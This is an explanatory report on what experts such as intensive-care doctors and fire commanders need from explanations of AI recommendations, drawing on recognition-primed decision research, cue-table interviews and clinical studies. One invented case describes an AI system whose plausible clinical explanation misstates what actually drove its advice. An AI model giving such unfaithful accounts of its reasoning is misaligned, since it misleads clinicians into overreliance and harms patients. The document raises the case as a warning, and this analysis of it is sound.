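# What experts need from explanations of an AI's strategic recommendations

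## How experienced people decide, and what an explanation is for

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to their users. Much of its work has concerned classification, such as identifying the object in a picture and showing which parts of the picture led the system to that answer. Advice about what to do next differs because the person who receives it often has years of practice making that choice and is responsible for the result.

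In an invented case, an intensive-care doctor is treating a 61-year-old man in septic shock, a reaction to infection that has made his blood pressure dangerously low. He has had three litres of fluid through a vein, the usual first treatment, and his pressure has risen a little. The doctor is about to order another half litre when an AI system that reads his record recommends stopping the fluids and raising the dose of the drug that tightens his blood vessels. The extra fluid may end up in his lungs if the AI is right, but stopping may leave his kidneys short of blood if it is wrong. She has perhaps five minutes to accept the advice, reject it or change it, for example by giving a quarter litre and then checking him again.

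Advice of this kind is a strategic recommendation, which is a proposed course of action whose results come later and depend on how an opponent, a patient's body or events respond. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of an X-ray can look at the X-ray again. But this man's doctor can't see now what his kidneys will be doing at midnight, so she can only examine the reasons for the advice.

Commanders already work with such systems. The Thunderforge programme uses AI agents to help with mission planning across the US Pacific and European Commands, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of a Breaking Defense item. The summary also says that planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster, but it presents this figure alongside an eBook from the AI company Scale AI, which is a reason for caution. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on a targeting tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims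 to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Three months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. General use of AI is far wider. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) puts the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service at 1.5 million users within six months, though presumably most of them are not choosing between battle plans. In medicine, *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists diagnosing collapsed lungs from scans among the real-world tasks that explanation researchers have worked on. The intensive-care doctor has to go beyond diagnosis, because she must also choose a treatment and live with the consequences.

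### Recognition first, then a test

Whether an explanation helps an expert depends on how she decides. In the classical model, a decision maker considers a fixed set of options, weighs the likely consequences of each and picks the best. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects research on people deciding in real settings, which found that they often don't decide this way. One of the book's editors, the psychologist Gary Klein, proposed a different model, which he had first developed from interviews with fire commanders. In a recognition-primed decision, the expert recognises the situation as a familiar type, and this brings a workable action to mind without her having to compare options.

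The familiar type is usually closer to a prototype formed from many cases than to one remembered case, as *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* explains. The primer comes from ShadowBox Training, a company that teaches these skills. Once the expert has recognised the type, she knows four things more or less at once: which cues matter, what to expect, which goals are within reach, and what people typically do in a situation like this one. A cue is a sign that an experienced person uses to recognise what kind of situation she is in. Her expectations, called expectancies, are things that should happen, or that she should find, if her reading is right.

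A fire in a four-storey apartment building shows how these work together. The commander saw no smoke from the front, but through a basement window at the side he saw that the laundry chute was burning. He judged that a fire had just started in a vertical shaft. The goal was to put it out, and the cue to watch was how far up the chute the flames had got. He expected his crews to get above them in time, so he sent hoses to the first and second floors. Then the crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor, and back at the front he saw smoke coming from under the eaves. His expectancy had been wrong, and he now judged that the whole building was on fire. The goal became getting people out. The front stairway mattered because it was the way out, and the side stairway, where everyone had been working, no longer mattered. He called in a second unit and moved his crews to a room-by-room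 search. Everyone got out, though the building was lost.

The commander needed to notice that he had misread the fire. He did not need a list of alternatives at either point. In Klein and colleagues' account, expectancies are mainly useful for catching such misreadings. Experts continually check their understanding of a situation against what they expect to happen, and they look for more information when an expectation fails.

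When an expert recognizes a situation, an action comes to mind. If there is time, she uses mental simulation, running through the action step by step in her head to see whether it would work and where it could fail. If she finds no problem, she goes ahead. If she finds one, she tries to change the action to avoid it, and if she can't, she considers the next most typical action. For example, a team fighting a forest fire had planned to move its crews along a key road until one member pointed out that a slight shift in the wind would bring the fire straight across it. The others saw the danger, and the team switched to a less convenient road without listing the strengths and weaknesses of each. When there is no time for simulation, the expert takes the first action that came to mind, which is usually a reasonable thing for an experienced person to do.

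The intensive-care doctor's own plan has the same structure. She has judged that her patient is still short of fluid. The cue was that his pressure rose after each of the last two bags, her expectancy is that he will soon start passing urine, and the typical action is to give another half litre.

A scoring method would take her somewhere else. She would list the options, mark each one on every criterion that matters, and add up:

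$$\text{score of an option} = \sum_i (\text{weight of criterion } i) \times (\text{mark on criterion } i)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that protecting the lungs has a weight of 0.5, keeping up the blood pressure 0.3 and protecting the kidneys 0.2. Stopping the fluids scores 9, 6 and 5 out of ten, for a weighted total of 4.5 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 7.3. Giving another half litre scores 4, 7 and 7, for a total of 5.5. An AI system could print both totals beside its advice, but they would do little to help a doctor who thinks the man is still dry, because she doubts the diagnosis the scores are based on.

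The expert in Klein's model also looks for the first action that will work, not the best one (the economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing). She considers options one at a time and can act at any moment on the one she is considering, while someone scoring options in a table has to finish the table before choosing.

Across six groups of decision makers, Klein and colleagues found that the share of recognition-primed decisions ranged from 42% for tank platoon leaders in their first days of training to 80% for urban fire commanders, although the 80% includes trivial decisions as well as hard ones. Experienced design engineers, who were under no time pressure, used recognition for 60% of their decisions. The share also varied by type of decision. Wildfire commanders used recognition for 56% of their decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of those about organisation, such as whether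 to relieve someone of command. The coding was strict, since any sign that a person had compared two options, even briefly, counted against recognition. But much of the evidence is what people said about their own thinking, and someone can weigh alternatives without being aware of it.

Recognition is not always the right way to decide. Klein found that people compare options instead when their data are abstract figures rather than things they can see or hear, when different parties disagree, and when they will have to justify the choice afterwards. All of these conditions can easily occur in a hospital or a headquarters. He also warned that working out an enemy's next move means searching for the worst thing the enemy could do, and that relying on recognition for this can lead to tunnel vision and self-deception. Many strategic recommendations concern an opponent, so the recognition model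 is a better guide to how the doctor decides in five minutes than to how a staff officer decides over five days.

### What the explanation has to supply

Normally the doctor would read the situation first, and the action would follow from that reading. The AI's recommendation gives her an action without a reading, and it clashes with her own. She can work backwards by asking what sort of patient would make stopping the fluids the obvious thing to do, but this takes time and she may guess wrong. If the model describes her decisions well, a useful explanation would give her the missing reading, with the cues behind the advice and what should happen over the next hour if the advice is sound. It would also give her enough detail about the plan to imagine carrying it out and look for where it would fail. All this is an inference from research on people who decided without AI, so it needs its own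 evidence.

An explanation is information that helps a user understand why a system gave its advice, or how the system works, well enough to decide what to do with the advice. Whether a text or picture does this depends on the reader. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things to Others*, examined 73 archived cases of explaining, with a particular interest in complex systems and technologies. They treat explaining as an activity in which the explainer takes account of what the learner already knows and finds out whether the learner is satisfied. From the cases they developed two models, one of local explaining, which deals with why a device did something surprising, and one of global explaining, which deals with how the device works.

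For the doctor, the local question is why the system recommends stopping this man's fluids now. Global questions would be which patients it learned from, which measurements it uses and where it tends to go wrong. In practice, the two kinds overlap. Hoffman and colleagues describe a large collection of real explanations in which global accounts often included particular instances and local ones often included a generalisation. "It tends to recommend stopping fluids early in patients with weak hearts" describes the system in general, but it may be the most useful thing anyone could tell the doctor about tonight's advice.

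An expert has little reason to read an explanation when the AI recommends what she was about to do anyway. Hoffman and colleagues list surprise and broken expectations among the things that make people ask for one. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reports 2020 work by co-author Lamia Alam on a simulated diagnosis system. Explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. Local explanations immediately made users more satisfied with a decision, while global ones affected how well they felt they understood the system at the end. Both findings are about how users felt, not how well they decided. They suggest giving most global explanations during training and having local ones ready for when the expert disagrees with the AI.

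A local explanation that arrives at the right moment can still fail, and the doctor may not notice. It can fall short in fit, which is how well its form matches the way the user thinks through the decision, or in faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what produced the AI's recommendation.

Suppose the system recommends stopping fluids, and the doctor reads on the screen that the last bag barely moved the man's pressure, that the bases of his lungs have begun to crackle, and that his oxygen level should hold steady within an hour of stopping. A colleague might say the same at the bedside. The explanation fits the way she decides, because it gives her cues and an expectancy, and she can picture what comes next. Now suppose an engineer edits a copy of the record. Deleting the crackles and the flat pressure response doesn't change the recommendation, but deleting a booking for a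 kidney scan flips it to "continue fluids". The system had learned from a hospital where most patients with that booking had already had too much fluid, and a separate program wrote a plausible clinical reason to go with the output.

The crackles may be real, and stopping may even be right. But the doctor thinks she has a second opinion on the man's lungs, when the recommendation was based on his scan booking. The next patient with a booking may have dry lungs, and the program will still produce a plausible explanation for him. Mueller and colleagues point out that an explanation can persuade people without adding to their understanding, partly because people tend to overrate how well they understand complex systems. The better an unfaithful explanation fits the way doctors think, the more persuasive it is likely to be, and the greater the danger of overreliance, which means following the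 AI's recommendation when it is wrong. Conversely, a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, may stay close to the calculation but be in a form that no doctor thinks in.

Finding out which content helps experts decide better requires measuring their decisions, because asking whether they liked the explanation won't answer that. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish four questions: whether an explanation meets the accepted criteria for a good one, whether it satisfies its users, whether they actually understand it, and whether their performance improves. The answers can differ, and common sense is a poor guide to whether performance will improve. In one experiment they describe, on judgments about nutrition, people who saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation made better decisions than people who saw both. An explanation helps the intensive-care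 doctor if, more often than with the recommendation alone, she stops the fluids when the AI is right and keeps them running when it is wrong.

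## Finding out how the experts size up a situation

A designer who wants to show the intensive-care doctor the cues behind a recommendation must first know which cues doctors like her use. Textbooks list some. Asking her directly may not add many, because people who recognise a situation at a glance often struggle to say how they recognised it. An interviewer using the critical decision method instead asks her about one difficult case she has handled, and works out from her account what she noticed and how she interpreted it.

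Klein's research company developed the method in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. It built on the psychologist John Flanagan's technique for collecting accounts of critical incidents. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the procedure and the groups researchers had tried it on by then, including paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers.

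### From an interview to a table of cues

Choosing whom to interview is difficult. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service are poor measures of skill, that the most skilled people may be too busy to take part, and that some of them dislike talking about their work. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, which used the method to improve decision support, required board certification, five years of full-time clinical work and recognition by colleagues as an expert. The choice also depends on who will read the explanation. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition* interviewed both heart specialists and emergency physicians for a system to support the treatment of congenital heart disease. A cue that a specialist relies on may mean nothing to an emergency physician who has never learned to recognize it.

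In an invented example, a designer asks a senior consultant for a recent case in which someone with less experience might have gone wrong. Mistakes are welcome, since they reveal a lot about how people use what they know. The consultant describes a woman with pneumonia whose doctors gave her too much fluid, telling the story from beginning to end while the designer mostly keeps quiet. Klein's teams found that people cooperated more when they felt listened to rather than interrogated.

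Then the two of them go back over the case and build a timeline of what happened, how long each thing took and what the consultant knew at each moment. At 21:10 the woman's third litre finished and her blood pressure rose. By 21:30 it had fallen back. At 21:40 a junior doctor started a fourth litre, and at 22:05 the consultant arrived, stopped it and raised the dose of the drug that tightens the blood vessels. Firefighters often also draw a map at this stage, and a sketch of the bed and its monitors might serve the same purpose here.

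The designer marks on the timeline each moment when the consultant's view of the patient changed. At 22:05, for instance, the consultant's goal changed from filling the patient's circulation to keeping the patient's lungs dry. The designer also marks each decision point, a moment when somebody could have done something else, whether or not anyone noticed the choice at the time.

The detailed questions come last, and the designer asks them about each marked moment in turn. What could the consultant see and hear? What was she trying to achieve, and what did she expect to happen next? What else could she have done, and what would a junior doctor have done? What did she wish she knew? What would have happened if she had let the fourth litre run? Klein and MacGregor found hypothetical questions like the last one especially good at bringing out expectancies. Klein's interviewers avoided simply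 asking "why", because that invites people to theorise about themselves. They asked people to recreate what they had been seeing, hearing and thinking. (Klein's teams also asked how consciously people had deliberated, but that was for basic research, and a designer can leave it out.)

Suppose the consultant first says she just knew the woman had had enough. When questioned, she remembers four things, which the designer writes up as follows. The clinical details and times are invented and are not a guide to treatment.

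| Cue | What it meant to her | What should happen if she is right | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure rose after the third litre, then fell back | The blood vessels were too slack for fluid alone to help | Pressure holds once the drug dose goes up | 10 minutes |
| Raising the legs, which sends blood back to the heart, made no difference to the pressure | The heart could not use more fluid | A small test dose of fluid makes no difference either | 10 minutes |
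| Faster breathing and new crackles at the bases of the lungs | Fluid was getting into the lungs | The need for oxygen stops rising once the fluids stop | 1 hour |
| Little urine, but warm hands | The kidneys were short of pressure, not fluid | Urine picks up once the pressure holds | 2 to 3 hours |

The last two columns give the reader of an explanation something to check. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, point out that a rule such as "leave if the roof is about to collapse" is no use to anyone who can't tell when that is about to happen. They contrast this vague guidance with the example of a commander who allowed about half a minute for his water to turn the smoke white, a test that includes a cue, a change and a time limit.

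Some cues are hard to record in a table. Klein and MacGregor admit that the cues behind recognised decisions were particularly difficult to obtain, because people were less conscious of them, and that cues came more easily when people had had time to deliberate. This is a problem for a method meant to study recognition. Other cues are easy to name but can't be conveyed in words. One commander heard from his crew that a factory roof felt spongy, and he went up to feel it himself, because every roof feels spongy to someone without experience. He judged that this one really was, and ordered his men off. An AI system could display "spongy roof", but the words would help only a reader who already knew the feeling.

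The stories are worth keeping along with the table. Klein and MacGregor found that administrators much preferred stories to tabulations. In one project, short case studies of how data analysts worked changed a sponsor's idea of their skill so much that he dropped his plan to build an expert system.

### What the fire commanders did

The laundry-chute fire was one of the incidents in the study that gave rise to the method. Klein and colleagues approached ten fire departments, and seven agreed to take part. The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had at least 12 years' experience and an average of 23. In interviews of about two hours, the officers described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. One fire, at an oil pumping station, was so large that the researchers counted it as three incidents. They identified 156 decision points across the 32 incidents and coded how the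 officer had reached each decision.

| How the officer reached the decision | Decision points | Made in under a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type | 127 | 114 |
| Deliberated between options | 18 | 5 |
| Constructed a new option | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 156 | 122 |

So the officers relied on a match at 81% of the decision points and deliberated at fewer than 12%. (One table in the study lists 132 decisions made in under a minute, but its column then adds up to ten too many. This report uses 122, which agrees with another of the study's tables and with the 78% in its text.) Only three of the 127 matches were to a particular remembered incident. In one, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Eight of the 18 deliberated decisions came from the pumping station, where the fire was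 unlike any the local firefighters had dealt with.

The researchers hadn't expected this. They had predicted that commanders under time pressure would compare just two options, and they considered that prediction radical. Their interviewers also asked about rules and comparisons first, and turned to other accounts only when an officer couldn't describe using either. When the interviewers suggested options the officers might have considered, the officers insisted they hadn't. If the questioning biased the answers, it probably made comparison look more common than it was.

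Still, the numbers are less reliable than they look. The officers described events from memory. Nineteen of the 32 incidents had happened within the past year, but four were more than five years old, including one from a decade earlier in which a floor collapsed over a hidden basement fire. Coding an incident took three to seven hours, and the team criticised each other's analyses but never formally checked whether two coders would agree. They coded answers such as "immediately" as under a minute. Their times also cover only the choice of an action, not sizing up the situation, which Klein and colleagues came to think was often the most important part. They studied how officers decided and did not score whether the decisions were right.

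The number of decision points also depended on the interviewers. The officers rarely saw themselves as choosing, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have considered, and sometimes had to suggest the options themselves. The researchers counted any moment with at least two options as a decision point, no matter who had thought of them. This makes comparison look rarer than it would if they had counted only the moments when an officer had more than one option in mind. The officers seldom did, but in the 28 cases where they had, they compared options in 16 according to the study's text, or 18 according to its coding table.

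The researchers had a category for decisions in which someone else gives the commander the options and he selects one, but no decisions fell into it. This may be the study's most important result for designers of AI explanations, because an AI recommendation puts the commander in much the same position. The nearest example in the interviews is only one incident, a car crash with the driver trapped inside. Firefighters were shouting for the commander to get the hydraulic cutting tool, which was standard procedure, but he had noticed that the supports of the car's roof were severed. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, went through this plan at least once more in his head, and then overruled the firefighters and carried it out successfully.

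Klein and colleagues hypothesized that under time pressure people would ignore decision aids that offer options, or would decide worse with them, and that aids to understanding the situation would help. They didn't test this in their interviews.

### Nurses and doctors

Interviews of this kind can bring out knowledge that is missing from clinical textbooks. In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported that experienced neonatal intensive care nurses recognised infections partly by signs that were not in the textbooks.

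Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, then studied necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a small baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five newer ones at three hospitals. She asked them each for one case in which they had rightly suspected the disease, one in which they had wrongly suspected it, and one in which they had missed it. Asking about mistakes was a good idea, because experts who choose their own cases might mostly pick their successes.

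This time the textbooks contained the common signs, but they often listed early and late signs together and covered little beyond the baby's abdomen. The nurses knew the order of the signs and what to look for next. Nearly all of the signs can have a harmless cause when they occur alone. An experienced nurse who sees one or two early gut signs, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, begins to suspect the disease and looks for more, including signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity. If she finds at least two early gut signs together with signs of infection, she will usually tell a doctor or the charge nurse so that they can stop the baby's feeds. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means that the baby needs attention at once.

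Militello divided the nurses' accounts into 117 stretches, each beginning when a nurse's assessment changed, and counted the cues in each. The nurses mentioned a growing belly in 45% of the stretches at the second of four levels of concern, but in only 19% at the highest. An explanation that listed "belly growing" without what it means at that stage would leave out much of what the nurses knew.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced nurses and the newer ones. All five of the newer nurses had at least two years' experience, which she suggests may be long enough to learn the strategies, though five people are too few to show whether she is right. If she is, a good cue table may record what competent staff know and the books omit, which would still be worth including in an explanation.

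All of this depends on what nurses remember and can put into words, whereas eye tracking does not. In *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* (2014), McCormack, Wiggins and colleagues asked six consultants and 12 trainees to assess a manikin of a baby with breathing trouble while a nurse briefed them at the bedside. The trackers worked for five of the consultants and nine of the trainees. In the first 90 seconds, the consultants spent an average of 11.4 seconds looking at the baby's head and face and 0.4 seconds looking at the nurse, while the trainees spent 3.0 seconds on the head and face and 8.4 on the nurse. The consultants also looked at the face for longer when the baby was having a seizure than when it was coughing, whereas the trainees' looking time barely changed.

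Eye tracking shows where a doctor looked but not what she learned from it, and the consultants may have been listening to the nurse. With so few doctors, the averages could also easily shift. But a designer can still use eye tracking to check a cue table. If consultants say they watch the monitor and the tracker shows them watching the baby's face, someone should interview them again.

Researchers can also rely less on memory by interviewing experts sooner after a decision. *Expert decision-making in clinicians* (Irvine, Van Der Meer and Megiddo, 2025) studied doctors in a British urgent-care unit who took calls from GPs and paramedics and decided where each patient should go. Irvine, herself a consultant, listened to the calls and interviewed the doctor for three to five minutes straight afterwards. She also made notes on her own decisions. The study covers 67 decisions, 47 by consultants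 (six of them hers) and 20 by trainees. The researchers sorted them into categories adapted from Klein's.

Both groups most often based their decisions on familiar types of situation. The consultants said a solution would come to mind by itself, they would check whether it would work, and another would come to mind only if it didn't. This closely matches what the fire commanders described, and the doctors were recalling events from only minutes earlier. The trainees mostly described thinking of several solutions and choosing between them, except when a patient clearly needed admission. Only the consultants came up with new solutions.

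The two groups also had different goals. The trainees tried to reach a specific diagnosis, while the consultants tried to rule out the urgent ones, so an AI system that led with the most likely diagnosis might suit the trainees better. The consultants' goals also changed with the state of the unit. When it was overcrowded or about to be, they sent more patients to the outpatient area, and they agreed that this was good decision-making. A cue table for these doctors would need a row for the number of free beds.

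Irvine and colleagues studied only three trainees at one hospital, with one observer who was also a participant. It is encouraging that their findings match those of the fireground study, but they had borrowed its categories, which makes some agreement more likely.

### Asking people what they want explained

Asking experts what explanations they want would be quicker. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and had seven planned questions, including how someone had explained a system to the interviewee and what the interviewee needed to know about it. The researchers used the answers to write a "Stakeholder Playbook", which lists what people in different roles want explained and what explainers should be careful about.

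Only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Several didn't care how the AI worked. More wanted to know what data it had learned from, whether those data suited the task, and where it fails. They also wanted to talk to the developers and to experiment. One asked, "If I change x, what's going to change in the model?" He also described having to brief a commander on an answer without knowing where it came from, and said he sometimes ran his own analysis alongside.

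A designer wouldn't learn from these answers to mention the crackles in a patient's lungs, because the interviewees were talking about AI systems, while the consultant in the critical decision interview talks about a patient. But an interview about a case from before the AI arrived won't reveal that a doctor wants to know which hospitals the AI's training data came from. A designer probably needs both kinds of interview. The designer can use the cue table to decide what appears beside each recommendation, and answers like those in the Playbook to plan the training and documentation that users get beforehand.

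If the cue table and the Playbook disagree about what should appear beside a recommendation, the cue table deserves more weight because it comes from what people did in real cases, while the Playbook records preferences. The Playbook's sample also included few end-users. Only four of the 18 participants described themselves as end-users, and that wasn't the main role of any of the four at the time. Hoffman and colleagues also note that nobody volunteered an opinion about formats such as heat maps and tables of feature weights. None of the planned questions mentioned formats, so their silence doesn't show what they thought of feature attributions.

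### How many interviews, and how to spot a poor table

Researchers have not established how many interviews are enough. The fireground study used 26 officers, Militello used 19 nurses, and the infectious-disease researchers used ten experts. Researchers thought these samples were worth publishing, but that doesn't show that ten is enough. A sensible rule is to continue until two or three consecutive interviews add no new rows to the table. At the fireground study's rates, ten interviews about one incident each would take about 20 hours of the experts' time and another 30 to 70 hours of coding.

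A poor table usually looks tidy. Its rows could have come from a textbook, and some entries, such as "patient deteriorating", are conclusions rather than cues. The last two columns are empty or contain vague entries such as "improvement" and "soon". Comparing the table with the standard textbook, as Militello did, takes an afternoon. If the interviews have added nothing, not even an order for the signs, then either the textbook is unusually good or the interviewer accepted the experts' first answers without asking follow-up questions.

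Some cues look convincing only because nobody asked about false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crackles came up in eight of ten cases in which a patient really had too much fluid, and in seven of ten in which the doctor suspected it wrongly. The cue is then barely more common when the suspicion is right:

$$\frac{8/10}{7/10} \approx 1.1$$

If crackles had come up in only one of the ten false alarms, the ratio would be 8, and the row would be worth keeping. Experts choose which cases to describe, so these ratios don't estimate how often anything happens on a ward. They can still show that a cue doesn't distinguish the two situations.

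A second coder can find a different fault. Militello had two people independently code 24 of her 117 stretches and calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 1 means two coders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. If they agree on 20 of 24 entries (83%) and would agree on half by chance, kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.67. Militello's coders scored 0.81 for cues and 0.82 for how worried the nurse was, but only 0.50 for what the nurse did. A designer who got 0.50 for the cues should define them more clearly before using any of them in an explanation.

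Showing the finished table to the people who supplied its contents is a weak test, because Klein and MacGregor report that interviewees have nearly always been pleased with how accurately the reports described them. A harder test is to find a doctor who took no part, tell her about a new patient up to the moment a cue from the table appears, and ask what she expects to happen next and how soon. If her answer doesn't match the row for that cue, the row may be wrong or may describe a habit of one hospital.

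## Showing the cues that matter

A designer with a good cue table still has to connect the cues to the AI system's inputs. An input, or feature, is a single value the model receives, such as a heart rate or a sodium level. The easiest explanation to build is a list of the inputs behind the recommendation. The intensive-care doctor might see this list for the man in septic shock at 22:00. All the numbers about him are invented.

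| Input | Latest value |
|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | 59 mmHg (low) |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% (normal) |
| Oxygen through the mask | 6 litres a minute |
| Breathing rate | 26 a minute (fast) |
| Urine in the past hour | 15 ml (very low) |
| Fluid since arrival | 3.0 litres |

Everything in the list is correct, and the doctor knew most of it already. A designer could use a method such as Shapley values to show how much each input contributed to the recommendation, but the doctor would still have to work out what the numbers mean together.

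The man's record also contains cues, though no single line of the list shows them. His oxygen saturation has been 96% all evening, which looks fine. But at 20:00 he needed 2 litres of oxygen a minute to keep it there, and now he needs 6. His lungs are getting worse, but the doctor can see this only by considering both readings together and comparing them with those from two hours ago.

The latest blood pressure reading also doesn't show how the pressure has changed. It was 58 before the last bag of fluid, 64 when the bag finished and 59 forty minutes later. The doctor has been treating the rise as a sign that fluid is working, but the rise didn't last.

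Another cue is something that hasn't happened. If the patient were only short of fluid, he should be passing more urine after three litres, but he isn't. In *Missing Pieces*, Van Gelder (2016) summarises Gary Klein's advice on noticing things that didn't happen, and points out that an expert whose expectation fails may feel only uneasy. A display that names the missing event could give an uneasy doctor something specific to check.

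The same value can also mean different things in different patients. Fifteen millilitres of urine an hour suggests a lack of fluid in someone who has been given none, but suggests it less strongly in someone who has been given three litres. Militello's nurses likewise interpreted a swelling belly in light of the other signs. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) reviewed incidents from a variety of natural settings to learn how people first become concerned that something is going wrong. Cues to a problem can be subtle and depend on context, which is partly why the incidents didn't fit earlier accounts that people add up discrepancies until the total passes a threshold.

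A modern model may well combine its inputs much as an expert would, but an explanation that only lists those inputs doesn't show how they were combined, so the doctor has to work that out herself.

### What doctors did with eight kinds of AI information

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how different kinds of AI information affect doctors' thinking about sepsis. They first joined six care teams on morning rounds in the intensive care units of four hospitals and interviewed clinicians afterwards. The clinicians mostly wanted help with complex patients, and their habits varied widely even within one hospital system.

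The researchers then asked 25 doctors to think aloud while choosing treatments for four real patients from a hospital database. The doctors could look through 56 measurements for each patient and read a summary. They had AI information for three of the four patients.

All the AI information came from one model, which searched the database for the 100 cases most similar to the patient on the screen. The researchers presented what it found in eight ways and called each a "reasoning cue". This is a broader use of "cue" than Klein's, since a predicted death rate isn't a sign anyone could notice in a patient. In the table, a vasopressor is a drug that tightens the blood vessels.

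| AI information | What the screen showed | Influence the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical features | Up to three features that the patient shared with similar patients | None |
| Unusual features | Features in which the patient differed most from them | Doctors went back to conflicting signs |
| Risk score | How many similar patients died in hospital, or were on vasopressors 12 hours later | A high or low score added confidence, and a middling one led some doctors to try a little fluid and watch |
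| Difference in risk between plans | Whether similar patients who had a given plan did better or worse | Doctors chose between plans, or stopped worrying about the choice |
| How common a plan was | How many similar patients had it | Reassurance, or second thoughts if few had |
| Agreement among peers | Whether more than 60% of similar patients had the same plan | Some doctors moved towards the majority |
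| Mention of a plan | Any plan named on the screen | Doctors considered it |
| Recommended plan | A plan presented as the best | Doctors accepted it, adapted it, or rejected it with reasons |

Some of these can't appear alone. For example, a difference in risk between plans makes no sense unless the screen names a plan. The researchers therefore built seven interfaces that combined them. One showed typical and unusual features. Two showed a risk score, either for needing vasopressors or for dying, and two more let the doctor pick a plan and see its risk. One showed what earlier clinicians had done, and the last only recommended a treatment.

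The researchers identified eleven patterns of influence in the recordings, most of which a study would have missed if it had recorded only whether doctors followed the AI. The AI information sometimes led doctors to consider an alternative, take inspiration from a surprising result, or second-guess a plan. It also helped them resolve contradictions and judge how much more information to gather. Doctors also found confirmation for their own plans, accepted the AI's plan, adapted it, or worked out why they rejected it. When comparing plans, they came to prefer one or acknowledged that the plans were about equally good.

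The study is good evidence that AI information can change doctors' thinking in these ways, but weak evidence about how often it does. All 25 doctors were fellows, who have finished their general training and are only beginning to make such decisions on their own, so experienced consultants may react differently. Only five or six doctors saw each combination of patient and interface. Most interfaces combined several kinds of information, so it is hard to tell which kind had the effect. The researchers also did not measure patient outcomes or score the decisions, so doctors who changed their minds may have made worse decisions.

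### Unusual or typical features

The best argument for showing unusual features comes from a patient the researchers called Deborah. She was in her sixties, and her blood pressure was low although she was already on a vasopressor. The screen flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluid, but according to the written summary, her latest heart scan showed no current valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag spent extra time looking for other signs of how well her heart was working. They decided the valve problem had resolved and she could take more fluid. None of the six doctors who had no AI for her case gave her more than a litre of fluid.

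The model would have advised against giving Deborah fluids, so an unusual feature led doctors away from the model's advice. That is good if the advice was wrong. It may have been, since the clinicians who actually treated her gave her more than a litre, but that doesn't prove they were right.

Typical features had no observed influence on any of the doctors, but they shared a screen with the unusual features, and the doctors may have looked only at those because they were more interesting. It may still be worth showing a little of what is typical, since one line on the type of patient the AI took this man to be could help the doctor catch a misreading quickly.

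Unusual features have a cost too, because a value can be rare without mattering. Suppose a screen checks 56 measurements and flags any value in the most extreme 5% for similar patients. Even if nothing important is wrong, the average number of flags per patient will be:

$$56 \times 0.05 = 2.8$$

The designer can use the cue table to remove flags that no expert would act on.

None of this shows that displaying cues improves decisions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to a cue display. The researchers built it for treating badly injured children, and the physicians they interviewed wanted it to be concise and to highlight abnormal values and changes over time. In the test, 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians decided under time pressure whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

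With this display, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times the odds without AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the display may have made no difference. When the display also gave recommendations, a quarter of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong, the odds were 1.80 times those without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. One possible reason for the weak result without recommendations is that the display mostly repeated what the clinicians were hearing at the same moment, though some of them found it useful for keeping track and checking their logic.

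### Before or after a first impression

The fellows in the sepsis study wanted to see a patient's unusual features only after they had assessed the patient themselves. One said, "I still want to look through first myself." Another saw a flag on a patient's heart rate, which was slow even though low blood pressure usually makes it fast. This doctor would have given the patient the usual treatment at first, and thought harder about the heart rate only if things weren't going well.

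Research on anchoring, the pull that a suggested answer has on a person's own, supports them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the pull of AI advice on assessments in pathology, using this ratio:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{own estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{own estimate}}$$

If an expert estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight in the study was 0.51, so people moved about halfway to the AI's figure, whether or not this improved their answer. The AI's influence seemed to get stronger under time pressure. Making an estimate first doesn't remove that influence, but a doctor who hasn't made one can't tell that the AI has influenced her.

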